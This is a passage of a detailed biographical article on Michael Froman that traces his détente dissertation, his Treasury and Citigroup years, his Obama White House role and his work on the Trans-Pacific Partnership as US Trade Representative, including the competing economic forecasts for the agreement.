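# Michael Froman: from Obama's economic adviser and US Trade Representative to president of the Council on Foreign Relations

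## How did Froman come to international economic policy?

Michael Froman (born 1962) is an American lawyer and former trade negotiator. Since June 2023 he has been president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a private membership organisation founded in 1921 that runs a think tank and publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House and Treasury from 1993 to 1999 and then at the bank Citigroup. From January 2009 to June 2013 he was Barack Obama's deputy national security adviser for international economic affairs. He then served until January 2017 as US Trade Representative (USTR), the cabinet-level official who advises the president on trade and negotiates trade agreements. USTR also refers to the office the representative heads, which is part of the Executive Office of the President. He joined the payments company Mastercard in 2018 and left it for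 CFR.

### A doctorate on détente

Froman originally planned to study medicine at Berkeley. He took a year off after high school, during the 1980 presidential election, and worked for an organisation that gave him the chance to meet Ronald Reagan, Jimmy Carter and the independent candidate John Anderson. He recalled in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* that the experience turned him towards government. He reapplied to colleges and went to Princeton, partly for its programme in public and international affairs. His 1985 senior thesis, *Negotiating from Strength*, was about the role of power in US–Soviet arms control.

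Froman stayed with the subject at St Antony's College, Oxford, where the military historian Michael Howard supervised his doctorate on the idea of détente in American political discourse from 1952 to 1985. Détente, the policy of easing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, is most closely associated with Richard Nixon's presidency.

Froman finished the doctorate in 1988, before law school, although the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk introduced the work in 2025 as a "1992 dissertation". Macmillan published the book, *The Development of the Idea of Detente*, in October 1991, and St. Martin's Press brought out a New York edition dated the same year. The book has 179 pages, 55 of which are references.

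Froman started from the wide support among Americans, beginning in the early 1950s, for better relations with Moscow. They disagreed about what better relations would require. According to the publisher's synopsis, administrations from Eisenhower to Reagan wavered over whether peaceful relations required a fundamentally different Soviet Union or whether Washington should accept the existing one and coexist with it. A treaty or a trade deal could serve either aim, so officials could agree to one while disagreeing about its purpose.

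Those who hoped for transformation usually looked to linkage, the practice of tying progress on one issue to conduct on another, to bring it about. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, a study of great-power politics in the region, Nixon wanted détente on a broad front, not a "selective" one. In negative linkage, a government withholds something its rival wants until the rival behaves. Froman was interested in positive linkage, in which two governments cooperate on what they both want and one then tries to use that cooperation as leverage in their disputes.

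He concluded that positive linkage had mostly failed and called the thinking behind it a "misguided assumption". Cooperation where American and Soviet interests overlapped did not easily lead to cooperation where they clashed. In a familiar example, Washington and Moscow signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons systems in 1972, but three years later Moscow was backing the Cuban intervention in the Angolan civil war. The Soviet government wanted arms control for its own reasons and saw no need to make concessions in Africa in return.

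Finally, Froman wrote that détente had "no greater liability" than the public's belief that the Soviets were exploiting it at America's expense. Policy therefore had to rest on reciprocity, with each side visibly giving something, and reciprocity had to rest on "reasonable expectations". If a president promises that engagement will change the Soviet system, ordinary Soviet behaviour starts to look like cheating, even if Moscow has kept every bargain.

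The other camp soon had a counterargument. The Soviet Union dissolved within three months of Macmillan's publication date, and some historians give part of the credit to the human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki Accords, a product of détente. Engagement may therefore have done more to transform the Soviet Union than Froman allowed, but it would have done so slowly and by encouraging dissidents inside the Soviet bloc, rather than through the bargaining leverage whose failure he described.

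### The same question about China

Froman put the book on a shelf when the Cold War ended and assumed nobody would open it again. In the autumn of 2025, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, read passages of it back to him in *CFR's Mike Froman on Détente 2.0 and Running a Think Tank* and asked what they implied for China. Froman thought the United States faced the old choice again. Either it could change China's course in some basic way, or it had to accept China as it is and agree on "rules of the road" for managing conflicts.

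He also pointed to a large difference. The Soviet Union never mattered much to the world economy, whereas the American and Chinese economies depend on each other. In theory, this should give positive linkage a better chance, since a shared interest in trade offers more to bargain with than anything Washington and Moscow had in common. Froman raised that possibility, along with the hope that cooperation on climate change might spread to other issues. But he conceded that the results had been "relatively limited" because Beijing kept areas of common interest apart from areas of competition and conflict, which is close to what he had written about Moscow.

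China and the United States also depend on each other. China restricted exports of magnets in April 2025 and later that year showed that it was willing to require export licences much more widely. Froman compared the situation to mutual assured destruction in the Cold War, when neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return, because neither government can now escalate the trade conflict without being hurt itself. He also cited the Cold War wheat trade as evidence that rivals can keep trading goods of no strategic importance, although he mistakenly said that the Soviets sold wheat to the Americans, rather than the Americans to the Soviets.

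Schneider asked why Washington had applied the same theory to China after trying it on the Soviet Union, and after Froman had published his conclusions about that attempt. The Clinton and Bush administrations, and Obama's in its first half, had spent two decades building common interests with China in the belief that Beijing would "see the light". Froman answered that liberal, market-oriented ideas seemed to have no serious competitor after 1991, and that China really was moving towards markets under Jiang Zemin and Zhu Rongji. People who expected political pluralism to follow were "probably being overly optimistic", he said, and few anticipated that Xi Jinping would stop or reverse some of the reforms.

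This explains why the hope was reasonable in the 1990s. It explains less well why officials held on to it for so long, and Froman was an official in two of the three administrations that Schneider named. He partly conceded this, saying he shared some of the Trump administration's scepticism about the big standing dialogues with Beijing, which he had helped to manage and which took thousands of hours of work to produce communiqués of doubtful value.

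Schneider returned to the subject later, when Froman argued that stability depends on tackling China's subsidies, excess capacity and export-led growth. Schneider asked whether this was another attempt to transform a country domestically through diplomacy. Froman said no. The old hope had been that the Soviet system would collapse, he said, while he wanted only rules that would let China and everyone else coexist without undue tension. The distinction is fair with regard to collapse, but subsidies and a growth model are domestic policy, and a Chinese leader might well take a request to change them as a request to change the system. The book left its two camps divided over how much a country must change at home before others can live with it, and Froman's answer leaves that question open.

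### Harvard, Europe and an assignment to trade

After Oxford, Froman went to Harvard Law School, graduating in 1991, magna cum laude according to Princeton SPIA's *Council on Foreign Relations Announces Michael Froman Will Serve as New President* (2023). He worked on the student-edited *Harvard Law Review* while Obama was its president, and describes himself as "a mere editor". The two bonded over politics during late-night snack breaks, according to The Washington Post's *The representative behind the largest international trade deal in U.S. history* (2015). They lost touch until Obama ran for the Senate in 2004.

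After law school Froman spent about a year in Europe. He spent part of it with the American Bar Association's legal assistance programme in Albania, one of several projects that sent American lawyers to help formerly communist countries rewrite their laws. Harvard Law School has called him a director of the programme, while LittleSis' *Michael Froman*, a profile in an online database of influential people, calls him a "liaison". He was also a member of the Forward Studies Unit in Brussels, the European Commission's in-house group for long-range thinking.

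Froman came to trade policy more or less by accident. In 1992 he won a White House Fellowship, a programme that places promising young professionals with senior officials for a year. He worked for Roger Porter, a Harvard professor who was then President George H. W. Bush's adviser on economic and domestic policy. Bush was running for re-election and Froman was a Democrat. As Froman tells it, Porter said that "the only thing I can trust you with is trade policy". Froman had not paid much attention to trade before then.

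Froman now calls his move from arms control to trade a natural outgrowth of his interest in negotiation. There is some truth in this, though it sounds a little tidy in hindsight. Reciprocity, which he had set as a condition for a durable détente, is also the basis of trade talks, in which each government opens its market in return for access to the other's.

Froman stayed on after Clinton won the election. From January 1993 to December 1995 he worked for both the National Security Council (NSC) and the National Economic Council (NEC) in the White House. The NSC dates from 1947 and coordinates foreign and defence policy across departments. Clinton created the NEC in 1993 to do the same for economic policy, which had no body of similar standing until then. Froman worked on international economics, which both bodies dealt with. The NEC's first director was Robert Rubin, a former co-chairman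 of Goldman Sachs, so Froman was on Rubin's staff before either of them reached the Treasury.

Several online biographies overstate Froman's rank in these years. For example, the timeline attached to *Michael Froman Oral History, interview 2*, part of the University of Virginia Miller Center's series on the Obama presidency, lists him as a deputy national security adviser from 1993 to 1995. He was a director for international economic affairs, according to a 2009 Harvard Law School report and his official Council on Foreign Relations biography, *Michael Froman*. A director is a staff member with a portfolio, well below a deputy adviser, and Froman was thirty when he started. The two jobs are easy to confuse because the post he took under Obama in 2009 also spanned the two councils and had a title ending in "for international economic affairs".

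His work as a director is less clear. The LittleSis profile mentions only work on "a wide range" of trade and foreign investment policies. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 and the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, but the profile is too vague to show whether he worked on either.

### Bosnia and the Treasury under Rubin

Rubin became Treasury secretary in January 1995, and Froman followed him into the department about a year later as deputy assistant secretary for Eurasia and the Middle East. The U.S. Government's *The Plum Book (United States Government Policy and Supporting Positions)* (1996), the list of federal posts that Congress publishes after each presidential election, includes him under that title. He ranked below an assistant secretary, an under secretary, the deputy secretary Lawrence Summers, and Rubin. Both office directorships listed under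 him were vacant, so his only named subordinate was a financial attaché in Moscow. Timothy Geithner held a post of the same rank, covering monetary policy. When Froman returned to government in 2009, he already knew Summers and Geithner, who were both senior figures in Obama's first administration.

Froman covered the former Soviet Union and Central and Eastern Europe, but he spent much of the year on the Balkans. The Dayton Accords had ended the war in Bosnia in late 1995, and he worked on the economic parts of the settlement. According to the U.S. Government's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton asked Congress in 1996 for $820 million to support the NATO-led force in Bosnia and its mission, including $200 million for civilian tasks such as economic reconstruction, police monitoring and mine clearance.

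About every six weeks, Froman flew out with an American delegation and shuttled between Sarajevo, Zagreb and Belgrade. He remembers arguing about carrying out what the parties had signed with Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president who later died while on trial for war crimes, though he notes that he was one of several US officials in the room. Froman had written two theses about negotiating with an adversary, and this was his first sustained practice at it.

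In January 1997 Rubin made Froman his chief of staff, a post that Sylvia Mathews had held the year before. Froman kept it until July 1999 and says he probably learned more from it than from any other job he had in the Clinton administration. A Treasury chief of staff has no policy area of his own. According to LittleSis, Froman advised Rubin on everything from tax and financial regulation to the budget and communications, made sure the department carried out the secretary's priorities, and spoke for Rubin to the White House and other agencies. The department was also broader than its name suggests, with twelve operating bureaus that then included the Customs Service, the Secret Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms.

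Financial crises took up much of Rubin's attention in these years. In July 1997 Thailand let its currency fall after running short of the reserves needed to support it. Investors then pulled money out of other Asian economies, and Indonesia and South Korea had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which required them to raise interest rates and close failing banks. Russia defaulted in August 1998 and Brazil devalued in January 1999. The Mexican rescue dates from early 1995, when Froman was still at the White House, though he has included that crisis among those of his Treasury years.

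The Treasury's conduct remains in dispute. A commentary on Rubin's resignation, published on the left-wing site ZNetwork, argued that the department effectively controlled the IMF, and that governments that refused the IMF's terms also lost access to the World Bank and often to private lenders. Its main example was Japan's August 1997 proposal for a $100 billion fund to steady Asian currencies, which Summers was assigned to block. The department's defenders replied that a second fund with easier terms would have let governments put off needed reforms.

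Froman's role in this is hard to establish. The commentator criticized Rubin and Summers, whom Froman also credits with managing the crises. Froman says of himself only that he took the lessons to heart. His job put him close to the decisions, and a chief of staff can have considerable influence by controlling what reaches the secretary's desk, but that is not enough to conclude that he helped make the policy.

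Rubin stepped down in July 1999, and Froman left the same month. He went first to CFR, where he helped direct a task force on economic development in the Balkans. He then moved to Citigroup, where he worked with Rubin again, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

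## What did he do at Citigroup and in Obama's White House?

### Insurance, emerging markets and infrastructure

Froman joined Citigroup in 1999, although some online biographies say 2001, after Clinton left office. When he left a decade later, the bank paid him partly "in recognition of" his service since 1999. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, quoted that phrase in written questions to Froman, which Grassley's office later published. Froman had left the Treasury only in July 1999, so his time at CFR either lasted a few months or overlapped with the bank job.

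Citigroup was then a year old, formed by the merger of the bank Citicorp and the insurance and brokerage group Travelers. The combined company could stay intact only if Congress repealed parts of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Rubin had supported repeal as Treasury secretary and joined Citigroup a few months after leaving office. Critics of both men usually begin with this sequence of events.

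At Citigroup, Froman was at different times chief of staff in the chairman's office, head of strategy for emerging markets and chief executive of CitiInsurance, the bank's international insurance business. By May 2007 he was chief operating officer of Citi Alternative Investments, which ran hedge funds and other specialised funds. *Citi Alternative Investments Launches Citi Infrastructure Investors*, a company announcement carried by the Spanish newspaper elEconomista, lists these posts. The new infrastructure business raised money to buy assets such as water companies, which bring in steady income for decades. Froman was to oversee it and a fund for sustainable development. He left for Washington less than two years later, too soon for anyone to judge the investments.

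Some hedge funds in Citigroup's Alternative Investments division collapsed in 2008, and Citigroup had to take back assets that the division had kept off the bank's balance sheet. But the largest losses came from mortgage securities in the investment bank, a separate part of the company. Martens and Martens (2016) are therefore only partly right when they write in *WikiLeaks*, a post on their blog Wall Street on Parade, that Alternative Investments "blew up the bank". Froman was involved in the division's problems because he had managed its daily business, though his own funds were in infrastructure.

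### The lists of October 2008

Froman returned to politics by volunteering policy advice to Obama's 2004 Senate campaign, and he introduced Obama to Rubin. LittleSis considered the introduction extraordinarily valuable because it gave Obama access to Wall Street fundraising circles that would otherwise have been Hillary Clinton's. Rubin himself endorsed Clinton in November 2007, but Froman stayed with Obama and became a bundler, collecting campaign donations from many people. He raised $200,000, according to *Obama's Big Sellout* (Taibbi, 2009), a Rolling Stone article attacking the president's economic team.

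In 2008 Froman sat on the twelve-member advisory board of Obama's presidential transition. John Podesta, Bill Clinton's last chief of staff, co-chaired the transition. In October 2016 WikiLeaks published emails that hackers had taken from Podesta's account, including several that Froman had sent from his Citigroup address.

Froman sent the best known of these emails on 6 October 2008, four weeks before the election, with the subject line "Lists". One attachment named women for senior jobs, another named non-white candidates, and the third outlined a possible cabinet, with names beside 31 posts. The same day he sent Obama a similar email headed "Diversity", according to Courthouse News.

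The journalist David Dayen wrote in The New Republic that the outline was "almost entirely on the money". It listed Eric Holder for Justice, Janet Napolitano for Homeland Security, Robert Gates for Defense and Rahm Emanuel for chief of staff, and Obama appointed all four. It listed Rubin, Summers and Geithner for the Treasury. Dayen concluded that a Citigroup executive had mapped out almost the whole cabinet before the election, and that the "Bob Rubin school" of Democrats had won control of economic policy without a public argument. He blamed that school for the administration's leniency towards banks and for a stimulus he thought too small.

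Dayen makes a good point that the three names for the Treasury offered little choice, since one was Rubin and the other two were his protégés.

His claim that the cabinet was settled is much weaker. Froman told Podesta that the names came "recommended by various sources" and that the lists would keep growing. He listed some people for more than one job, including Clinton for State or Health and Human Services and Holder for Justice or White House counsel. Other shortlists in the leak included suggestions that were never adopted, such as Michael Bloomberg as head of the Environmental Protection Agency (Bravender, 2016, *Bloomberg, Schwarzenegger floated for EPA, DOE chiefs in ’08*).

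Even some of the correct guesses were luck. Dayen counts Kathleen Sebelius at Health and Human Services as one of them, but Obama first chose Tom Daschle and turned to Sebelius only after Daschle withdrew in February 2009. Dayen also counts Peter Orszag as budget director, but nine days after the "Lists" email, Froman wrote that Orszag might be "enticed to the NEC", a different job. On 30 October, Podesta was still asking Obama who should run the economic staff during the transition, and Obama replied that he would answer the next day.

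The emails do, however, show Froman doing staff work for the transition, though he may not have had a staff title. In messages that appear in *WikiLeaks Bombshell* (Martens and Martens, 2016), he sounded out candidates, told Podesta that one possible deputy Treasury secretary was "quite a bit out of date", and asked colleagues to check spreadsheets of names for posts below cabinet rank. These messages undermine a defence made before the leak by The American Prospect (2009), which argued in a point-by-point reply to Taibbi that Froman was on the advisory board and not on the transition staff.

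Taibbi had also written that a Citigroup executive, in effect, gave Geithner the job of Treasury secretary. The Prospect's answer is stronger on this point. Obama knew Geithner from briefings during the financial crisis, when Geithner was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and people had expected the appointment long before Froman joined the transition. Froman helped with the vetting.

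Taibbi's complaint about the overlap between the two jobs is still fair. He wrote that Froman stayed at Citigroup for two months while helping to choose the officials who would shape its future. The overlap was longer than that, since Froman was already emailing Podesta about personnel on 18 September. Neither Dayen nor the Martenses quote a message in which he asked for anything on the bank's behalf. But the government rescued Citigroup twice that autumn, and the next Treasury secretary would have a large say in how it survived. Someone on the bank's payroll should probably not have been collecting names for that job, even if he did it honestly.

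### What Citigroup paid him

The New York Times reported in April 2009 that Froman had received more than $7.4 million from Citigroup between January 2008 and his move to the White House. Over roughly the same period, the government put $45 billion into the bank and guaranteed about $300 billion of its assets. Obama had called that winter's Wall Street bonuses "shameful".

Most of the total came from bonuses. Orrin Hatch, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee when it considered Froman's nomination as USTR in 2013, put them at more than $5 million over the two years, according to the committee's *Nomination of Michael Froman* (2014). Citigroup paid Froman another $2 million when he left, partly for his service and partly for giving up his carried interest (a manager's share of a fund's profits) in two funds.

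Froman's bonus for 2008, more than $2 million, drew the most criticism. Citigroup paid it around the time it announced an annual loss of $18.7 billion. Grassley asked Froman why it was "morally acceptable" to take the money. Froman answered that senior management had awarded it for his individual performance, in line with the practice at the time. He said he had decided in 2009 to give the net proceeds to charity and had given away about 75 percent by June 2013.

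Froman made that pledge in March 2009, promising to donate his bonus if he received one, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Michael Froman ’85, deputy national security adviser*. But according to Taibbi, Citigroup paid him $2.25 million in January, so either one of the dates is wrong or Froman made a conditional promise about money he already had. The promise covered his 2008 bonus after tax, but not his earlier bonus or the $2 million.

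That last payment is harder to assess. A share in Citigroup's profits would have given an official an obvious conflict of interest, and Froman said he gave up the two interests on the advice of White House ethics officials. He transferred a third interest to his wife, also on their advice. But Citigroup's management set the price. In the Senate's *Finance Committee Questions for the Record* (2013), Froman said he did not know what the interests had been worth or how much of the $2 million was a reward for service, so his answers don't show whether the bank paid more than they were worth.

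On the tax question, a White House spokesman told reporters that Froman had "paid every penny", according to The Hill's *Senate Republican criticizes Obama over nominees’ financial holdings*. The White House also said the proceeds of the Citigroup holdings he sold were taxable as ordinary income rather than at the lower capital gains rate. Hatch complained that Obama condemned such bonuses and then promoted people who had taken them, but he did not accuse Froman of breaking any law.

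### A job between two councils

As deputy national security adviser, Froman reported both to the national security adviser, at first James Jones, and to the director of the National Economic Council, at first Lawrence Summers.

Froman had two bosses because many questions belong to both councils. Sanctions on an oil exporter are a security measure, but they can also raise the price of petrol. A complaint about China's currency may please American manufacturers but make it harder to get Beijing's help with North Korea. If each council had its own staff for these questions, the president could receive conflicting recommendations. To avoid this, Clinton created a shared staff, on which Froman worked in the 1990s, and George W. Bush and Obama kept it.

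Froman, who had no department to run, had to get the Treasury, the State Department, USTR and others to agree on a position, or put their disagreement clearly before the president. By late 2009 he was spending much of his time on economic negotiations with China, according to The American Prospect. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) commentary counted him among the most talented people around Obama and noted that he was a former top aide to Rubin, the connection Dayen held against him.

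He was also Obama's sherpa, the official who prepares a leader for a summit. Months before the leaders meet, the sherpas negotiate the agenda and begin drafting the joint statement, putting brackets around any words that a government has not accepted. Each sherpa also finds out what departments at home will support. At the summit they keep working on the text, often overnight, and take to the leaders only the disputes they cannot settle themselves. Afterwards they follow up on the promises and start on the next meeting. Finance ministries hold parallel talks on banking and the IMF.

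Froman did this for ten summits, according to Princeton SPIA. That matches the six G20 and four G8 meetings between April 2009 and June 2012. The Pittsburgh summit of September 2009 is a better example of his work than the first, in London, which came about two months after he started. The United States also hosted Pittsburgh, which gave it more control over the agenda.

In Pittsburgh, the leaders made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, which gave China, India and Brazil a permanent place in discussions that the G8 had dominated. They also agreed to review one another's policies, hoping that Americans would save more and China and Germany would rely less on exports. The reviews carried no penalties, and large trade imbalances persisted.

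Two other promises depended on what governments did after the summit. The leaders agreed to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term, an American proposal. They set no deadline and let each government decide which of its subsidies were inefficient, and several later reported that they had no inefficient ones. They also agreed to move at least five percent of IMF voting shares to emerging economies. Governments settled the details in 2010, but Congress did not approve the change until December 2015.

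International economic policy in 2009 was largely about banks, which also complicates a defence of Froman's move from Citigroup. The Prospect had stressed that he handled international economic policy and generally stayed out of domestic financial policy. But at the Pittsburgh summit, leaders called for higher bank capital and endorsed limits on bankers' pay, including an end to multi-year guaranteed bonuses. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve did the technical work for the United States, so Froman did not write these rules.

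### The Major Economies Forum

Froman also chaired the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate and co-chaired the Transatlantic Economic Council, a body for reducing regulatory differences with the European Union, according to NCC Washington Report (2013), an industry newsletter. Obama had launched the forum in March 2009 for 17 economies that produced about four-fifths of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The United Nations climate talks required consensus among more than 190 participants. The smaller forum could look for compromises first, but it could not bind anyone.

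The forum's clearest result came in July 2009, when its leaders, including those of China and India, met in L'Aquila, Italy, and recognised the scientific view that global warming should not exceed two degrees Celsius. They could not agree to halve world emissions by 2050. The two-degree limit went into the Copenhagen Accord that December. The forum helped win large developing countries' support for the limit, but the European Union had been promoting it since 1996. Froman shared the work with Todd Stern, the State Department's climate envoy.

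### Three inherited trade agreements

The Bush administration had signed trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea in 2006 and 2007, but Congress had not approved them when Obama took office. Many Democrats objected to the killing of trade unionists in Colombia and to Panama's role as a tax haven. American carmakers complained that they could sell very little in South Korea. Obama sought extra commitments from all three governments before asking Congress for a vote. Ron Kirk was then US Trade Representative, and Froman had a key role in negotiating the final details for the White House, according to NCC Washington Report.

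The largest of the pending trade agreements was with South Korea. Obama and President Lee Myung-bak hoped to settle its revised terms at the Seoul G20 summit in November 2010 but failed, and their negotiators reached a deal about three weeks later. The United States could keep its 2.5 percent tariff on Korean cars until the fifth year, instead of removing it at once for most of them, and each American carmaker could sell 25,000 vehicles a year in Korea that met American rather than Korean safety standards. Korea got more time to remove a tariff on pork. Ford and the United Auto Workers union, which had opposed the original agreement, supported the new one.

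Panama agreed to share tax information, and Colombia accepted a plan to protect union members and prosecute those who attacked them. Congress approved all three agreements in October 2011, and they took effect in 2012.

Hatch argued that the long delay had kept American exporters "on the sidelines". He had a point, at least on Korea, where European companies began to benefit from their own agreement eight months before American companies did. By delaying, the administration got better terms for carmakers and the support of a union that rarely backs trade agreements.

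In 2013, after the Korean agreement had taken effect, Hatch complained that the Korean government was still using pirated software and had not set up an independent review of drug prices, according to Senate Finance Committee records. Froman replied that there had been significant progress on the software and that USTR was still pressing Korea on the review. Critics later pointed to the US goods trade deficit with Korea, which more than doubled between 2011 and 2015. But the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, estimated in 2016 that the deficit would have been larger without the agreement.

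Max Baucus, the Democratic chairman of the Finance Committee, credited Froman in 2013 with completing trade agreements and with initiatives that had raised American exports by more than 40 percent. The credit for the agreements is fair, but Baucus was generous about exports, because the increase is measured from near the bottom of the 2009 collapse in world trade and exports would have recovered a good deal without Froman.

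## What did he achieve, and fail to achieve, as US Trade Representative?

### The confirmation

The Senate confirmed Froman on 19 June 2013 by 93 votes to 4. Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, Carl Levin and Joe Manchin voted against him, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Michael Froman to Be United States Trade Representative* (2013).

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat in her first year as a senator, called Froman "highly qualified" but opposed his nomination over secrecy. USTR was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a planned trade agreement among Pacific countries, and only governments, members of Congress and selected advisers could read the draft. She asked Froman to publish the draft, or at least a version that hid which country had proposed what. She also asked him to disclose which of about 600 outside advisers, many from industry, saw which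 documents. He answered "No, no, no", according to Warren (2013), in *Sen. Warren's Floor Speech in Opposition to Michael Froman's Nomination*.

In written answers to the Senate Finance Committee, Froman said that any member of Congress could see the negotiating text, that USTR had consulted the two main trade committees hundreds of times since 2010, and that it had put plain-English summaries online. Governments usually defend secrecy on the grounds that they can't offer a concession if lobbies at home attack it before they get anything in return. Warren answered a cruder argument, that publicity would turn people against the agreement. She said that if so, the United States should not be making it. There was a precedent for publication, since the Bush administration had released an anonymised draft of a free trade agreement for the Americas, but those talks collapsed, so they don't show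 that publication is harmless.

Other senators asked about $490,845 that Froman held in a Citigroup fund in the Cayman Islands. The fund's address was Ugland House, a building with nearly 19,000 registered companies, which Obama had called possibly "the biggest tax scam in the world". Froman told the Senate Finance Committee that he had invested through an employee programme to diversify his savings. The fund passed its gains and losses on to investors, who reported them on their own tax returns, and he said he knew of no tax benefit to himself. White House lawyers had reviewed the holding in 2009 without telling him to sell it. He agreed to sell it within 90 days of confirmation.

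His explanation is plausible, since an American who invests in such a partnership generally owes the same tax wherever the partnership is registered. As with the bonuses, Hatch directed his complaint at Obama, and Grassley spoke of the president's "double standard", according to The Hill's *Overnight Money*.

Froman took over an office of fewer than 250 people that had ranked last among small agencies for effective leadership in a 2012 staff survey. He told the committee that the agreements under negotiation would give the United States free trade with 65 percent of the world economy. He also said having no agreement was better than having a bad one.

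### What the TPP covered

The TPP grew out of a small agreement among Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. The United States, Australia, Peru, Vietnam, Malaysia, Canada and Mexico joined the talks between 2008 and 2012, and Japan joined in July 2013, a month after Froman took office. The twelve countries produced 36 percent of world output in 2014, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC). The United States already had trade agreements with six of the other eleven, so most of the new American access was to Japan, Vietnam, Malaysia, New Zealand and Brunei.

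Japan was by far the largest of these markets. It agreed to cut its tariff on fresh and frozen beef from 38.5 percent to 9 percent over 16 years. In return, the United States would remove its 2.5 percent tariff on Japanese cars, but only after 25 years. Richard Burr of North Carolina had told Froman that a badly negotiated agreement could endanger 35,000 textile jobs in his state. Froman promised him a "yarn-forward" rule, under which clothing qualifies for lower tariffs only if member countries make the yarn, the fabric and the finished garment. The TPP included that rule, with exceptions for scarce materials.

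Much of the agreement covered matters other than tariffs. It limited the help governments could give to state-owned companies that compete with private ones, and it opened some government contracts to foreign bidders. It protected the flow of data across borders and generally barred governments from requiring companies to keep data on local computers. Other chapters dealt with patents, copyright, labour rights and the environment. The agreement also allowed foreign investors to take a government to private arbitration instead of a national court.

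### Getting permission from Congress

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, so Froman could negotiate an agreement but not put it into effect. Under trade promotion authority, Congress sets negotiating goals and then votes on the finished agreement as a whole, without amendments. Other governments are reluctant to make their last and most painful concessions if Congress can reopen the bargain afterwards. The previous authority had expired in 2007. At the 2013 hearing, Max Baucus asked Froman twice whether Obama was actually requesting a new one, and Froman said yes both times.

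It took two more years. A bill introduced in January 2014 stalled because Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, opposed it. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Hatch, now chairman of the Finance Committee, wrote a new bill with the Democrat Ron Wyden and Paul Ryan, a House Republican. The Senate passed it 62 to 37 in May 2015, together with aid for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

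Most House Democrats voted against the workers' aid, which they normally supported, to defeat the package. The aid failed by 126 votes to 302 on 12 June, although trade promotion authority passed by 219 to 211. Republican leaders then put the authority in its own bill, which the House passed by 218 to 208 and the Senate by 60 to 38. Obama signed it on 29 June. Congress approved the aid separately.

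Only 28 House Democrats voted for the final bill, so Froman, who was negotiating for a Democratic president, had a mandate that came mostly from Republicans. He would need nearly all of their votes again to pass the TPP.

### Biologic medicines and the last days of talks

Ministers failed to finish the agreement in Hawaii in July 2015 and met again in Atlanta at the end of September. They still disagreed about biologic medicines, how much foreign dairy produce Canada would admit, and how much of a car had to be made in member countries for it to qualify for lower tariffs.

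Biologics are drugs made in living cells, such as antibodies for cancer or arthritis. A company that develops one must run clinical trials to show it is safe and effective. A competitor with a close copy would like the regulator to rely on those trials, because repeating them is slow and expensive. Data protection prevents this for a fixed period, twelve years under American law, even if the original drug has no valid patent.

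The American drug industry and Hatch wanted the TPP to protect biologics for twelve years. Australia gave five years and refused to go further because its government subsidises medicines and would have to pay the higher price for longer. Japan and Canada gave eight, and several poorer members had no specific protection for biologics. Froman's position was awkward because he was asking other countries for twelve years when Obama's budgets had proposed cutting the American period from twelve to seven to save money.

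The ministers agreed that a country could give either at least eight years of data protection, or at least five years plus other measures that would "deliver a comparable outcome in the market". The wording allowed Froman to tell Congress that the result was effectively eight years, while Australia's trade minister told Australians that nothing would change. Froman called the outcome a balance between rewarding new medicines and making them affordable, and noted that no earlier trade agreement had set a minimum for biologics. Poorer countries also got extra time to comply.

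Hatch objected that the TPP fell far short of the American standard of twelve years, which the 2015 law had directed negotiators to pursue. Sanders and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the agreement would keep medicines expensive. Froman could hardly have satisfied both sides, and none of the other eleven countries gave twelve years. But Hatch's committee would handle the bill. Two other Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Thom Tillis, represented tobacco-growing states and complained that the TPP let governments block arbitration claims by tobacco companies.

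### Three forecasts

Froman's case for the TPP rested partly on economic forecasts, but forecasters disagreed on whether the agreement would help or harm the American economy. The US International Trade Commission published the official forecast in May 2016 (USITC, 2016). It used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that describe how industries and households in each country buy, sell and hire. The commission projected the economy without the TPP, then lowered the trade barriers in the model and compared the results.

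USITC estimated that by 2032 the agreement would raise annual US income by $57.3 billion, or 0.23 percent, GDP by 0.15 percent, and employment by about 128,000 full-time jobs. Farming and food would gain most in percentage terms, while output in manufacturing, natural resources and energy would be 0.1 percent lower than without the agreement.

A study for the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours open trade, forecast a larger gain. Petri and Plummer, in *The Economic Effects of the Trans-Pacific Partnership*, estimated that the TPP would raise annual US income by $131 billion by 2030, or 0.5 percent of GDP. They used a similar model but expected the TPP to do more for services and foreign investment, and allowed for companies starting to export for the first time. They also expected large gains from removing barriers other than tariffs, such as differing product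 standards. Economists can't observe the cost of these barriers directly and have to estimate it, so this part of the forecast is less certain. Lakatos, Maliszewska and colleagues also arrived at 0.5 percent in a study for the World Bank, but Petri and Plummer co-wrote that study, so it was hardly independent confirmation.

In *Trading Down*, a Tufts University working paper, Capaldo, Izurieta and Sundaram (2016) instead predicted that the twelve countries would lose about 770,000 jobs by 2025, including 448,000 in the United States, where GDP would be about half a percent lower.

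The main disagreement was about unemployment. The other models assume full employment, so a worker who loses a job in a shrinking industry finds another in a growing one. Capaldo and colleagues argued that this assumption rules out the main danger of trade agreements from the start. They took projected trade increases from an earlier study by Petri and Plummer and put them into a United Nations model in which employment depends on total spending. In that model, if competition holds down wages, workers spend less, companies sell less at home and some jobs disappear permanently.

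The Congressional Research Service's *The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016) defended full employment as a reasonable assumption over fifteen years, because markets or government stimulus should restore it. It also noted that the United Nations model contains very little trade data and only four broad trade sectors, which makes it poorly suited to measuring what countries gain by specialising. In the Tufts forecast, American exports rise slightly relative to imports, so the predicted job losses come from weak spending at home and depend heavily on the forecast's assumptions about wages.

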